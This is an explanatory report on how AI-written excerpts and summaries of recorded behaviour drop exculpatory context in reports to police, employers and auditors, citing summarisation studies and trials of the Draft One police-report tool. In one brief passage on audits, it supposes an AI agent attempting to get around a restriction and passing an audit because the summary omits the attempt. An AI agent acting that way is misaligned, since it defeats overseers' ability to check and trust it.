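# How AI excerpts and summaries of observed behaviour distort reports to police, employers and auditors

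## How an AI system turns what it observed into a report

Companies, employers and police forces use AI systems to record and review what people do, and more recently what other AI systems do. When something in the recording looks wrong, a report may go to someone with the power to act on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sent more than 200 such reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Such a report is nearly always far shorter than the recording, so it can mislead even when everything in it is true, because it may leave out facts that explain or excuse the act.

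In an invented case, a man spends an evening working on a crime novel with a chatbot. In his third message, he explains that the book has a bitter, jealous narrator and asks for help with the narrator's voice. They trade drafts for an hour. Then he types, in character, "On Friday I'll wait in his garage and finish it." Software that scans conversations for threats flags the line, and the company sends only that line to the police, with the man's name and address. The man did write those words, so the report contains nothing false, and an officer who reads it has good reason to drive to his house.

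The novelist is the observed party, the person or AI agent whose behaviour the report describes. (An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages.) The police are the recipient, the third party who acts on the report. The full record is everything the system captured, which here is the whole conversation, including the third message.

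### From capture to decision

Reports about chatbot users, warehouse workers and AI agents go through much the same stages: capture, flag, excerpt, summary, human review, delivery and the recipient's decision. Some reports skip a stage or follow a different order, but each stage involves a choice about what to pass on. People at later stages usually can't see what was left out.

Whoever installs the system makes the first choice about what a report can include, often years before the event. A warehouse scanner logs the time of each scan but not what the supervisor said between scans. An AI agent's transcript, the step-by-step record of its messages, reasoning and actions, may lack the phone call in which its user gave permission. Even systems built for the same job capture different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes software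 that drafts police reports from facts an officer types in, a spoken interview with the officer, or body-camera recordings. Products that use body-camera recordings draft from a transcript of the audio, and only some also analyse the video. With the others, a gesture that nobody mentioned aloud is lost before drafting starts.

Software then flags behaviour that may need review, within limits that its operator has set. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools: classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known ones. Flagging discards more than any other stage, since most of what a large system captures is never examined further. Discarding this much can be reasonable. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) gives the example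 of a police search through video for a "person on a bicycle". The software may miss relevant frames, but if a search by hand would take weeks, finding any frames at all is a gain.

A flag also determines where attention starts, which is a problem for the novelist. His line about the garage looks like a threat, but a threat detector has no reason to flag his third message, which is about a book and its narrator.

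The next step is to decide how much of the record around the flag to keep. An excerpt is a part of the full record passed on word for word or as a clip, and either a software rule or a member of staff may set where it starts and ends. In the novelist's case, a rule that keeps five messages on either side of the flagged one would stop well short of the message that explains it. An excerpt can also leave out one side of a conversation. In a Brazilian case from 2026, police received a farmer's messages to ChatGPT but none of the chatbot's replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

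A summary is a shorter account of the record in new words, and a language model now often writes it. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes by repeatedly estimating what should come next and adding a fragment. Its user steers it with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language such as "summarise this conversation and list any threats". Most such systems choose words partly at random, so the same record can yield two different drafts. The model composes a new text rather than editing the record, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a particular line of the record will be reflected in the summary at all.

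Information can be lost at more than one step in this stage. Calder and colleagues describe a method of summarising body-camera video in which a model captions the frames and then ranks them by importance. The summary loses whatever the captions leave out, and then whatever ranks low. They also point out that a badly designed prompt can cause omissions, and that a model's built-in safeguards may remove swearing from a witness's account. Removing it matters when a case depends on exactly what somebody shouted.

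A human reviewer can dismiss the matter, escalate it, or correct the text. How much the reviewer can correct depends on what is on the screen. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time because, OpenAI says, automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The most serious cases go on to a deeper investigation. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, describes the reviewers as a small team with authority to ban accounts. By contrast, an officer who checks an AI-drafted police report was at the scene and works from memory as well as from the draft.

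When a company delivers a report, it may send only one line of a conversation that its reviewer read in full, because deciding what to hand over is separate from deciding what the reviewer needs to see. Lawyers, privacy rules and habit all influence what the company hands over. A report that a company sends to police on its own initiative is called a referral, and it may pass through several agencies, any of which can cut it further. The Brazilian referral went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and only then to the state police.

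Finally, the recipient decides what to do and whether to ask for more information first. A recipient in a hurry will act on the report alone.

### True statements, misleading report

Faithfulness and completeness in a summary are easily confused. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and complete if it keeps what its reader needs to judge correctly. A commission error, which makes a report unfaithful, is anything the report adds or changes without support from the record. An omission, which can make it incomplete, is anything the record establishes but the report leaves out.

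Here are three possible summaries of the novelist's evening. "The user wrote that he would wait in a man's garage on Friday and finish it" is faithful but badly incomplete. "The user has bought a knife and plans to attack a man on Friday" contains a commission error, since no knife appears in the conversation. "While drafting a crime novel, the user wrote a line in which the narrator plans an ambush" is faithful, and complete enough for a police officer. It leaves out nearly everything else about the evening, but no summary can keep everything, so completeness depends on who is reading and what they have to decide. An editor at a publishing house would need a different summary of the same conversation.

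That is one reason omissions are harder to check for. To find a commission error, a checker can take the report one sentence at a time and look for the support in the record. If there is no knife in the record, the sentence about the knife fails. To find an omission, the checker has to go through the record itself, with no sentence in the report to start from, and form a view of what this reader needed to know. People can reasonably differ on that. Calder and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard of a good summary to measure against, and that for witness statements, spotting either kind of error depends partly on what the people in the interview remember. (They put omissions and additions together under the one heading of completeness. Keeping them apart is more useful, because the check that catches one can pass straight over the other.)

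Readers tend to trust word-for-word excerpts because an accurate quotation is faithful almost by definition. But an excerpt can be the least complete kind of report. In the invented case, a rough paraphrase that mentioned the novel would have been more useful to the police than an exact quotation.

The problem predates AI, since police officers also leave things out of their notes. Calder and colleagues suggest that the arrival of automated tools may prompt people to pay more attention to this possibility. Omissions can help or hurt the person observed. They can make a strong case look weak, or make a weak case look strong, so that a suspect is charged who should not have been.

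### When context clears someone

Exculpatory context consists of facts in or around the record that tend to clear the observed party or make the act less serious. It can do this by changing what the act was, by showing that somebody allowed it, or by supplying a cause that lies elsewhere. A few hypothetical examples:

- A street camera catches a man dragging a woman backwards by the arm. Ten seconds earlier in the same footage, she steps off the kerb in front of a bus.
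- A warehouse system reports a worker as idle for forty minutes. The equipment log for that shift shows that her scanner had failed and that she reported it at once.
- Four log lines show an AI agent deleting a customer database. Further up the transcript, its user identifies the database as a test copy and tells the agent to remove it.

In all of these cases, the fact that clears the person is somewhere in the full record, so a better report could have included it. But often the record lacks that fact. For example, the worker's supervisor may have told her in person to sit down and wait, with no microphone nearby. A report that lacks this fact has not, strictly speaking, omitted it, because the record never contained it. Someone with access to the full record can find the failed scanner, but will learn about the conversation with the supervisor only by asking the worker.

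Context can also count against the observed party. OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless on its own even when the pattern across a long conversation suggests danger. A person who does mean harm can claim to be writing a novel as cover. Exculpatory context suggests innocence without proving it, so the recipient still has to weigh it, and can do so only if the report includes it.

OpenAI, one of the companies that send excerpts, has itself objected to selective quotation. When the family of Adam Raine, who took his own life after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued the company, it responded that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context", as PolitiFact reported. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal and said that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's side cited what the chatbot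 had written to him about suicide, including an offer to draft a note. Both sets of messages can be genuine, but someone who reads only one set will get a very different idea of the conversation from someone who reads only the other.

### What recipients can do with a report

Police have the strongest powers and often the least time. They can question, search, arrest and detain people. In the Brazilian case, officers arrested the farmer three days after the file reached the state police, because the messages seemed to point to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son before a set date. They found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances, and a police chief said the scene confirmed everything the platform had provided. The man, who denies any intent to harm his son, spent 54 days in custody, and by mid-September prosecutors had brought no charges, according to BBC News Mundo's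 *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026). Reports that police write themselves also affect later decisions. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such a report is generally the only written record of an encounter, and that charging decisions, insurance claims and misconduct inquiries all draw on it. A gap in the original report can remain when the officer testifies a year later.

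An employer can warn, discipline or dismiss a worker. Many employers also run the recording system, so the same organisation decides what to capture and flag, then judges the result. The worker may never learn that a fuller record exists.

Auditors check whether an organisation or a system meets a standard, and they can certify it, refuse to, or demand changes first. When they audit an AI agent, its transcripts may be too long for anyone to read through, so they work from summaries. A well-behaved agent can fail the audit because the summary left out the user's permission for what it did. Leaving out an attempt to get around a restriction can let a badly behaved agent pass, which harms everybody who trusted the certificate.

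There are five main views on what would make such reports safe to act on. Supporters of human sign-off consider a report good enough once a responsible person has read, corrected and signed it. Supporters of a right to complete the record want the observed party to be able to add the missing parts whenever someone uses a fragment against them. Supporters of minimal disclosure want companies to hand over no more of a private conversation than the danger requires, even if this loses some context. Supporters of a right of reply say that no report should count against a worker until the worker has seen the record and answered it. The fifth view, which concerns AI agents, is that auditors may rely on summaries as long as each statement can be traced to the full transcript, so that readers can check it.

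## How excerpts and summaries drop the context that explains an act

All five views respond to the loss of context on the way to the recipient. How that context is lost affects which safeguard can work.

Context can go missing in at least six ways. A sensor misses part of the scene, isolated words trigger a flag, or a review window cuts off earlier events. A length limit favours the main facts, a rewrite presents uncertain claims as fact, and repeated summarising removes context that earlier steps kept. Several of these can affect the same report.

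### What the sensor and the flag miss

A body camera on an officer's chest films only what is in front of it. If someone throws the first punch behind the officer and the camera records only the second, the man who hit back looks like the attacker, and no later step can recover the first punch from the footage.

Software that describes video in words can omit details the camera captured. *BodyCam-VQA* (2026), which presents a captioning system for police footage, notes that conventional captioning often overlooks fine-grained forensic evidence. Relying on memory instead of the footage also risks errors. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Boivin and Gendron, in which people who wrote a police report without reviewing the footage were almost four times more likely to make at least one factual error.

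Keyword flags ignore the surrounding sentence. Programmers "kill" a process when they stop a running program, and nurses routinely write about overdoses. An AI agent's log may contain the word "delete" several hundred times, nearly always about temporary files. Software that reads whole messages makes fewer of these mistakes, but it still picks the most alarming item from a large record, and selecting an item this way changes how much it proves.

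### How much one alarming line proves

Some invented numbers for the novelist's case show how large this effect can be. Suppose 2% of the users whom a company flags for closer review mean harm, so a flagged user has a 2% chance of meaning harm before anyone considers the line about the garage. Suppose also that 2% of the messages from users who mean harm contain alarming lines, compared with 0.1% of everyone else's. A message from a user who means harm is then 20 times as likely to contain such a line. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is right divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is wrong.

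In a hypothetical group of 100,000 flagged users, 2,000 mean harm. If a reviewer drew one message at random from each user's history, the draws would include an alarming line from 40 of those 2,000 users and from 98 of the 98,000 harmless ones. An alarming line drawn this way would therefore have about a 29% chance (40 of 138) of coming from a user who means harm.

In practice nobody draws at random. The software goes through everything, and the company passes on the worst line it finds. If q is the chance that any one message is alarming, and n is the number of messages, then the chance of at least one alarming message is

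1 − (1 − q)^n

Here 1 − q is the chance that one message is harmless, and (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that all n messages are. With 1,000 messages, the formula gives about 63% for a harmless user and practically 100% for a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 20 to about 1.6, and the probability that the user means harm is only about 3%.

| Messages searched | Harmless users with an alarming line | Dangerous users with an alarming line | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
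|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 29% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 18 | 27% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 9 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 | 3% |

A police officer who receives only the line about the garage can't tell which row applies.

Knowing how many alarming lines the user wrote would help. On these numbers, a dangerous user writes about 20 in 1,000 messages and a harmless user about one. A single alarming line in 1,000 messages therefore suggests the user is harmless, but quoting the line without the count makes it look like evidence of guilt.

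The formula assumes that one alarming message makes the next neither more nor less likely, but in practice alarming messages come in clusters. Someone drafting a thriller may write dozens in an evening, while someone planning a holiday writes none. In an extreme case, 5% of harmless users write violent fiction, 2% of those users' messages are alarming, and all other harmless users never write an alarming line. The average rate of alarming messages among harmless users is still 0.1%. But only 5% of harmless users now have an alarming line anywhere in their 1,000 messages, so the likelihood ratio is back at 20 and the probability at 29%.

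In this version, the strength of the line as evidence depends almost entirely on whether the user writes fiction. If he does, the line is almost no evidence that he is dangerous, because nearly every such writer would have produced one. The probability that he is dangerous then goes back to about 2%, provided that dangerous users are as likely as others to write fiction. The line is strong evidence against him only if he doesn't write fiction. The novelist says in his third message that he does, but the excerpt leaves that message out.

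A 3% chance that someone will be killed may still justify a knock on the door. It's a weak basis for an arrest.

### Where the window starts and stops

Context like the novelist's third message commonly falls before the review window, because people tend to explain a task before they start it and an AI agent's permissions often come in its opening instructions. A window can also end too soon, for example before the novelist decides that the chapter works better if his narrator goes home.

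A summary of the whole record avoids the cut-off, but language models don't treat all parts of a text alike. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) split news interviews and product reviews into thirds and measured how closely each summary resembled each third. About 6% of the summaries leaned clearly towards the beginning. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025), put the figure at about 10%. This lean would help the novelist, who explains himself early, but hurt a worker who gives her explanation at the end of a call.

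A summary can also include every event but put them in the wrong order. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarise 2,500 real customer-service calls and checked how well the summaries preserved 15 properties of each call. Event order did worst, with an average gap of 0.73 on a scale from 0 (perfectly preserved) to 1 (entirely lost). The test is strict because it compares each summary with an ideal order, but the errors matter to the staff on these calls because supervisors use such summaries to assess them. If a summary moves a customer's anger from before the employee's proposed solution to after it, the employee seems to have caused the anger.

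### Headline facts without their caveats

When space is short, a writer reporting on behaviour usually keeps the act itself, because it seems most important, and drops the circumstances, which look like detail. This is called decontextualization, which means keeping a main fact without the caveats and circumstances needed to interpret it.

The most direct test of how summaries affect decisions comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers of large US companies discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls in which managers presented results to investors. Language models, instructed to pick the most material facts, cut each document to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length. A separate decision model then read either the original or the bullet points and estimated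 the chances that investors in the company would lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between. The researchers averaged three readings of each text and repeated the exercise with a second decision model.

Their main measure is the decision flip, which occurs when the most likely outcome after reading the summary differs from the most likely outcome after reading the original. Some decisions would flip without any summary, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To measure this background rate, the researchers had the decision models reread the original filings, and 7.0% of decisions flipped. When the models read summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, 31.5% flipped. For the calls, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%. All four summarising models they compared produced more than twice the background rate of flips.

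Lee and colleagues then looked at what the summaries had lost. They broke each filing into single facts and labelled each one as headline, context or boilerplate. For example, a rise in sales is a headline fact, and the one-off order that caused it is context, because it changes how to read the headline. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries, so the summaries dropped a larger share of the context than of the other facts.

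The researchers ran an add-back test to check whether missing context caused the flips. They restored some of the omitted facts to summaries that had flipped a decision, then gave those summaries to the decision model. This brought back the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they restored the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts, so extra text alone can't account for the improvement. The gap was narrower for the calls, at 33% against 19% to 27%. Most flips remained even with the context restored, which suggests that missing context is only one of the causes.

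Flips on the filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with the number of bullets still at 20, when the prompt asked for the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact that gives each point its meaning. On the calls they fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be chance. The new prompt also specified the decision the summary's reader would have to make, which may account for some of the gain. Allowing longer summaries helped less. In a smaller test with up to 40 bullets, flips stayed well above the background rate.

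The choice of summarising model also affected decisions. Some models made companies look better than the original document did, and others made them look worse. On average, summaries of the same document by two different models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. In a call by the arms maker Lockheed Martin, managers said they couldn't yet put a figure on the business they might win from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, and warned that older programmes might bring further problems. One model's summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of growth and dropped the warning, while another's kept both the uncertainty and the warning. The decision model's judgement was neutral after it read the original or the second summary, but optimistic after it read the first. An employer who switched summarising software might likewise start disciplining different workers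 even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

Company filings differ greatly from police reports. Managers and lawyers put caveats into a filing on purpose, whereas the explanation in a chat or a shift log may be an offhand remark that nothing marks as important, so the loss could be worse in records of behaviour. But many such records are short, and Lee and colleagues found that context survived better in the shorter call transcripts. The decision makers were also language models, and a human reader might have noticed a gap and asked for more. A flipped decision is not necessarily worse, since the measure takes the decision based on the full text as the standard.

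### Tests with people and conversations

In an experiment reported in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, Alessa's team had 70 people read either product reviews or chatbot summaries of them. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, against 52% of those who read the reviews. The researchers had deliberately picked reviews whose tone the summary had changed drastically, so the gap of 32 percentage points shows how much a distorted summary can influence readers, but not how often that happens. Buying a product such as a headlamp is also a much smaller decision than arresting or dismissing someone.

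There is more evidence about what summaries of conversations lose than about what readers then decide. The customer-service summaries in Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' study left out nearly half of the names and identifiers in the calls. They gave too much weight to negative feeling and too little to the moments when staff built rapport, which an employee would want a supervisor to see. Models that wrote shorter summaries tended to distort more. With a prompt aimed at these faults, the summaries covered about 3.6 percentage points more of the content categories on average, but they were mostly longer too.

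A model can also soften a record. Alessa and colleagues tested small, now dated models on news interviews and found that 9% to 13% of summaries turned a negative text neutral, while 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found statistically significant but often small shifts in summaries of life-story interviews, and concluded that some of the models may still be good enough to use. None of these studies tested whether police officers, managers or auditors would decide differently from an incident record than from its summary, so the size of the effect on their decisions is still a guess.

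### Uncertainty rewritten as fact

A charge may depend on the difference between "I think he had something in his hand" and "He had something in his hand". Rewriting can remove words like "I think" even when space isn't short. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a radiologist offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite gave it as the explanation. Averaged over all the tasks, the models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of cases, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise it than to lower it.

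Another model judged whether certainty had changed, and it could have made errors of its own. To check its judgements, the researchers had 129 people judge a sample of the same pairs. People often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgements matched the group's average view better than a typical individual's did. People overstate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media coverage overstated about 30% of scientific findings.

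If a handover summary changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a doctor may start treatment instead of ordering another scan. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models write handover summaries and plain-language versions of clinical notes. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time, and they rewrote about two in five of the tracked statements as definite assertions. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty didn't fully prevent this. The rates are uncertain because the statements came from an automatic procedure that human reviewers found right 82% of the time.

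Spoken records may be especially likely to lose context when summarised. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with their summaries. The summaries had fewer conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I guess" or "sort of". The number of formal hedges rose slightly, but not enough to make up for the loss. Witnesses and workers mostly hedge in conversational language.

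Summaries can also make a claim broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It counted a summary as overgeneralized if it dropped the limits on whom a result applied to, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. One original text reported that a diabetes drug, at two specific weekly doses, had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, but the summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

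The same changes could do real damage in a report about a person. "She left her station twice on Tuesday" might become "She leaves her station", which turns two events into a habit. A recommendation to discipline her might follow, although nobody in the record had suggested one.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with specialists who summarise medical research for doctors. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher for the models. This is a demanding comparison, since a press office might have done much worse than the specialists. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of overgeneralizing. Anthropic's Claude models stayed close to the originals, so summarising with a language model doesn't have to lead to overgeneralizing.

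These results may not carry over fully to records of behaviour. The models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, although Belem and colleagues found a related tendency in small models that were current in 2026. One possible cause is also specific to science. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that developers may train models to trust scientific sources, which could lead the models to overrate scientific claims. Models wouldn't place the same trust in a shift log or a chat history.

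### Summaries of summaries

Long recordings often go through several rounds of summarising. *OmniEye* (2026) describes a system for police body-camera video that first records what happens in short windows of footage. A model then writes a brief narrative for each group of ten windows, about five minutes of video. Finally, it writes an overview of the whole video from those narratives and a tally of event categories, without going back to the footage. Witness interviews could go through a similar chain. Calder and colleagues list transcription, translation into English and drafting a chronological statement among the jobs that police could give to language models, and each tool could work from the previous one's output.

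Summarising a recording in separate parts is risky because later events can show that an earlier detail was important. Suppose that in minute 3, a shopkeeper tells a man to take a box out through the back door. In minute 40, the man runs out of the back door with a box. A model that summarises minute 3 on its own could easily leave out the shopkeeper's remark, and if it does, the man will look like a thief in the final summary.

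Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this kind of loss with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one set-up, a single AI agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent used the previous note and its own round to write a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The games' designers had fitted the rules of every game into 300 characters, so a good note was always possible. All six models tested learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

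Liu then let the writer of each note read the record of every earlier round, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. In the games with the greatest loss, this recovered 70% to 82% of what had been lost. The share of a game's rules in the notes of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rose from 24% to 47%. Most of the damage had therefore come from summarising summaries, and a smaller part from the length limit. Asking the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little. Working out the rules of a game is harder than describing an incident, and *OmniEye*'s chain is shorter than eight steps, so the loss in police work could well be smaller.

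The finding is more directly relevant to audits of AI agents. Many agents condense their history as they work, merging new events into a running summary. If an auditor's software starts from that summary instead of the raw log, it may have no record that the user gave the agent permission to delete a database.

Repeated rewriting can also change the meaning of the facts that survive. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts out of English and back up to 100 times. One news item, translated through Thai, began with a lorry driver who was fined because his load fell onto the road and wrecked a car. By the tenth round, a bus had received the fine, and by the fiftieth, the bus was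 receiving compensation because a rock had hit it, so the party at fault had become the victim. Police reports don't go through this many translations, and texts translated through French lost far fewer facts.

Liu recommends writing each new summary from the full record instead of from the previous summary. For a ten-hour shift of video, that means keeping the whole recording and processing it again each time.

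## Whether an officer's signature makes an AI-drafted police report safe

Supporters of human sign-off can accept that a language model will drop context, because they expect a person to notice and restore it. American police departments are now testing that expectation in daily work. Software drafts an incident report from a body-camera recording, and the officer who was at the scene reads, corrects and signs it.

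Most of the evidence comes from Draft One, which Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, announced in April 2024.

### How Draft One turns sound into a report

The software first transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of incident, how serious it was and whether it led to an arrest. A language model from OpenAI then rewrites the transcript as a first-person narrative. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual layout: date, time and the officer's identity, then the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion. The layout has no set place for reasons to think the suspect innocent.

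Axon also gives the model standing instructions. They cover what a good report looks like, what to include and leave out, and when to ask the officer for more, according to Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the *No Man's Hand* study, objected in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast, that neither officers nor their departments can see such instructions. So an officer may know the scene perfectly well and still not know what Axon told the model to leave out. (A vendor could even use the instructions to make its other products look good, as Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns.)

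The draft contains placeholders in square brackets, which prompt the officer to add details. The officer can fill them in or delete them. The officer then signs a statement. In the standard wording, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, officers confirm that they have reviewed the report in detail and made any necessary edits, that they believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection", and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can reword this statement or turn it off.

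According to Police Magazine, Draft One can only transcribe and analyse what people said. Suppose an officer stops a man outside a shop and asks whether he has paid for the jacket under his arm. The man is nervous and silently holds out a receipt. A draft might read, "I asked the man whether he had paid for the jacket. He said nothing." Both sentences are true, but together they make an innocent customer look evasive. A placeholder might prompt the officer to describe the man's behaviour, but nothing in the transcript indicates that there was a receipt.

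Draft One also left out speech in an Oklahoma City case, a police captain told the COPS Office (2025), the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing. Its report on a victim's dealings with a person who spoke no English contained the victim's words and none of the other person's, so any explanation that person gave was missing. Stanley's white paper also cites customers who found that the product did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy places.

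As of spring 2026, Axon still listed "Audio-Only Input" among Draft One's features. Its rivals Code Four and Abel use both audio and video, according to Law Officer's *Did a police officer turn into a frog* and A&E respectively. Either product might capture the receipt if its description of the video mentions a small piece of paper. But software that interprets images can also mistake a man reaching for his receipt for a man reaching for a weapon. Axon relies on the officer to supply what the microphone misses. Departments encourage officers to describe events aloud as they happen, and Axon now also lets them add typed or spoken notes afterwards.

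### The case for trusting the officer

People who favour sign-off say AI-drafted police reports differ from the other kinds mainly because the officer saw the receipt. The officer also has to answer for the report in court.

The recording also survives. Stephen Redfearn, the police chief in Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office that if a draft has the officer saying a driver seemed drunk, the footage will either support or undercut that. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective, went further, saying "Everything the AI–generated report says was heard". This slightly overstates the tool's faithfulness, since transcription can go wrong and a microphone can also pick up a television. It also doesn't address omissions. The man with the receipt doesn't dispute anything the report says; he objects to what it leaves out.

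Supporters have a stronger case when they compare AI drafts with what officers write unaided. People have complained about the completeness of police reports for a hundred years, as Adams pointed out on the RTI podcast, and a busy patrol officer may forget even a victim's phone number. In Boivin and Gendron's experiment, people who wrote without seeing the footage made far more factual errors, which suggests that memory alone is also a poor source. Users of AI drafts told the COPS Office that the software picks up speech the officer didn't notice or doesn't remember, and some of that speech could clear a suspect.

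Software can also prompt officers for missing facts. On a domestic call, Field Notes, a rival tool from Truleo, prompts them for the names and birth dates of any children and for any injuries. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, described an earlier version of this idea on the RTI podcast. He had made a paper checklist for car thefts because he thought at least one report in ten was false. Officers used it to ask whether the owner could account for the keys, was behind on payments or had recently changed insurance. Quinn's questions were meant to find reasons to doubt someone, but a department could just as easily add one about any explanation or document the suspect had offered. Adams knew of no study that had tested such prompts.

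Before the Oklahoma City police department started using Draft One, its officers compared their own reports with the software's. About half the time they changed nothing, and the other half they had to add missing information, though nobody published a proper count. The result supports both sides, since drafts often lacked something but officers noticed. However, these officers had their own reports to compare with the drafts, while an officer on an ordinary shift has only the draft.

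### Whether officers save time

Departments buy these tools mainly to save time, and they report large savings. Axon announced Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it had cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Adams considered the number "flimsy" because it rested on officers' own estimates. KQED reported that the same department also gave averages of 8 minutes with the software and 23 without, a cut of 65%. In Campbell, California, officers said they had saved a total of about 50 hours in a month. In Heber City, Utah, the police chief said a report that could once take an hour now takes about ten minutes, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026).

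Adams and colleagues ran the first randomized trial, with the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video that taught them to describe events aloud and check drafts thoroughly. The researchers used data from the department's computer system to measure how long 755 reports took, from when an officer opened a new report to when the officer submitted it for review.

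In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, reports in the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less on average, but this estimate was imprecise because a few reports stayed open so long that they dominated the averages. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted the result, was about 40 minutes. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower.

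Leaving out the longest 5% of reports gives a much clearer result. The rest took about 47 minutes without Draft One and about 3 minutes longer with it, with a plausible range from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. That range is consistent with a small saving, but not with an 82% saving on the report as a whole. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect.

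The researchers offer two explanations. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so writing the narrative took less time than Axon assumed. Much of the work is also data entry, with a separate record for each witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and writing the narrative faster doesn't shorten that. They also caution that they studied only one department. During the trial each shift got a new commander, and in the last week a police shooting took up much of everyone's time.

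KSL's *AI revolution* reports that an Axon product manager, asked about the study, said it had not yet gone through peer review and ignored what officers themselves said. The *Journal of Experimental Criminology* has since published it. Adams's team did ask the officers, and about half of those who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Some may have been right about their own reports, but the group as a whole was no faster, so testimonials are weak evidence. Manchester's department decided not to buy Draft One, which alone would have taken about 11% of the money the department had left after paying its staff.

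Police in Anchorage, Alaska, came to the same view after a free 90-day trial that ended in November 2024, though they gave no figures. Gina Burington, a deputy chief, told the city's assembly that the time officers spent reviewing drafts cut into the time they saved on writing (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). She also said that officers had to add things they had seen but not mentioned aloud.

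Language models have improved greatly since both trials, and newer versions may need fewer corrections for commission errors. Checking for omissions still takes time, however good the draft looks. In ten minutes, an officer can read a report and fix whatever seems wrong, but can't watch a forty-minute recording to find what the report lacks. Axon now shows the footage and transcript next to the draft, which makes each sentence quicker to check but doesn't point the officer to omissions, such as the receipt missing from the draft about the jacket. If a department reports very large time savings, part of the reason may be that its officers do little checking.

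### What reading a draft does to the officer's memory

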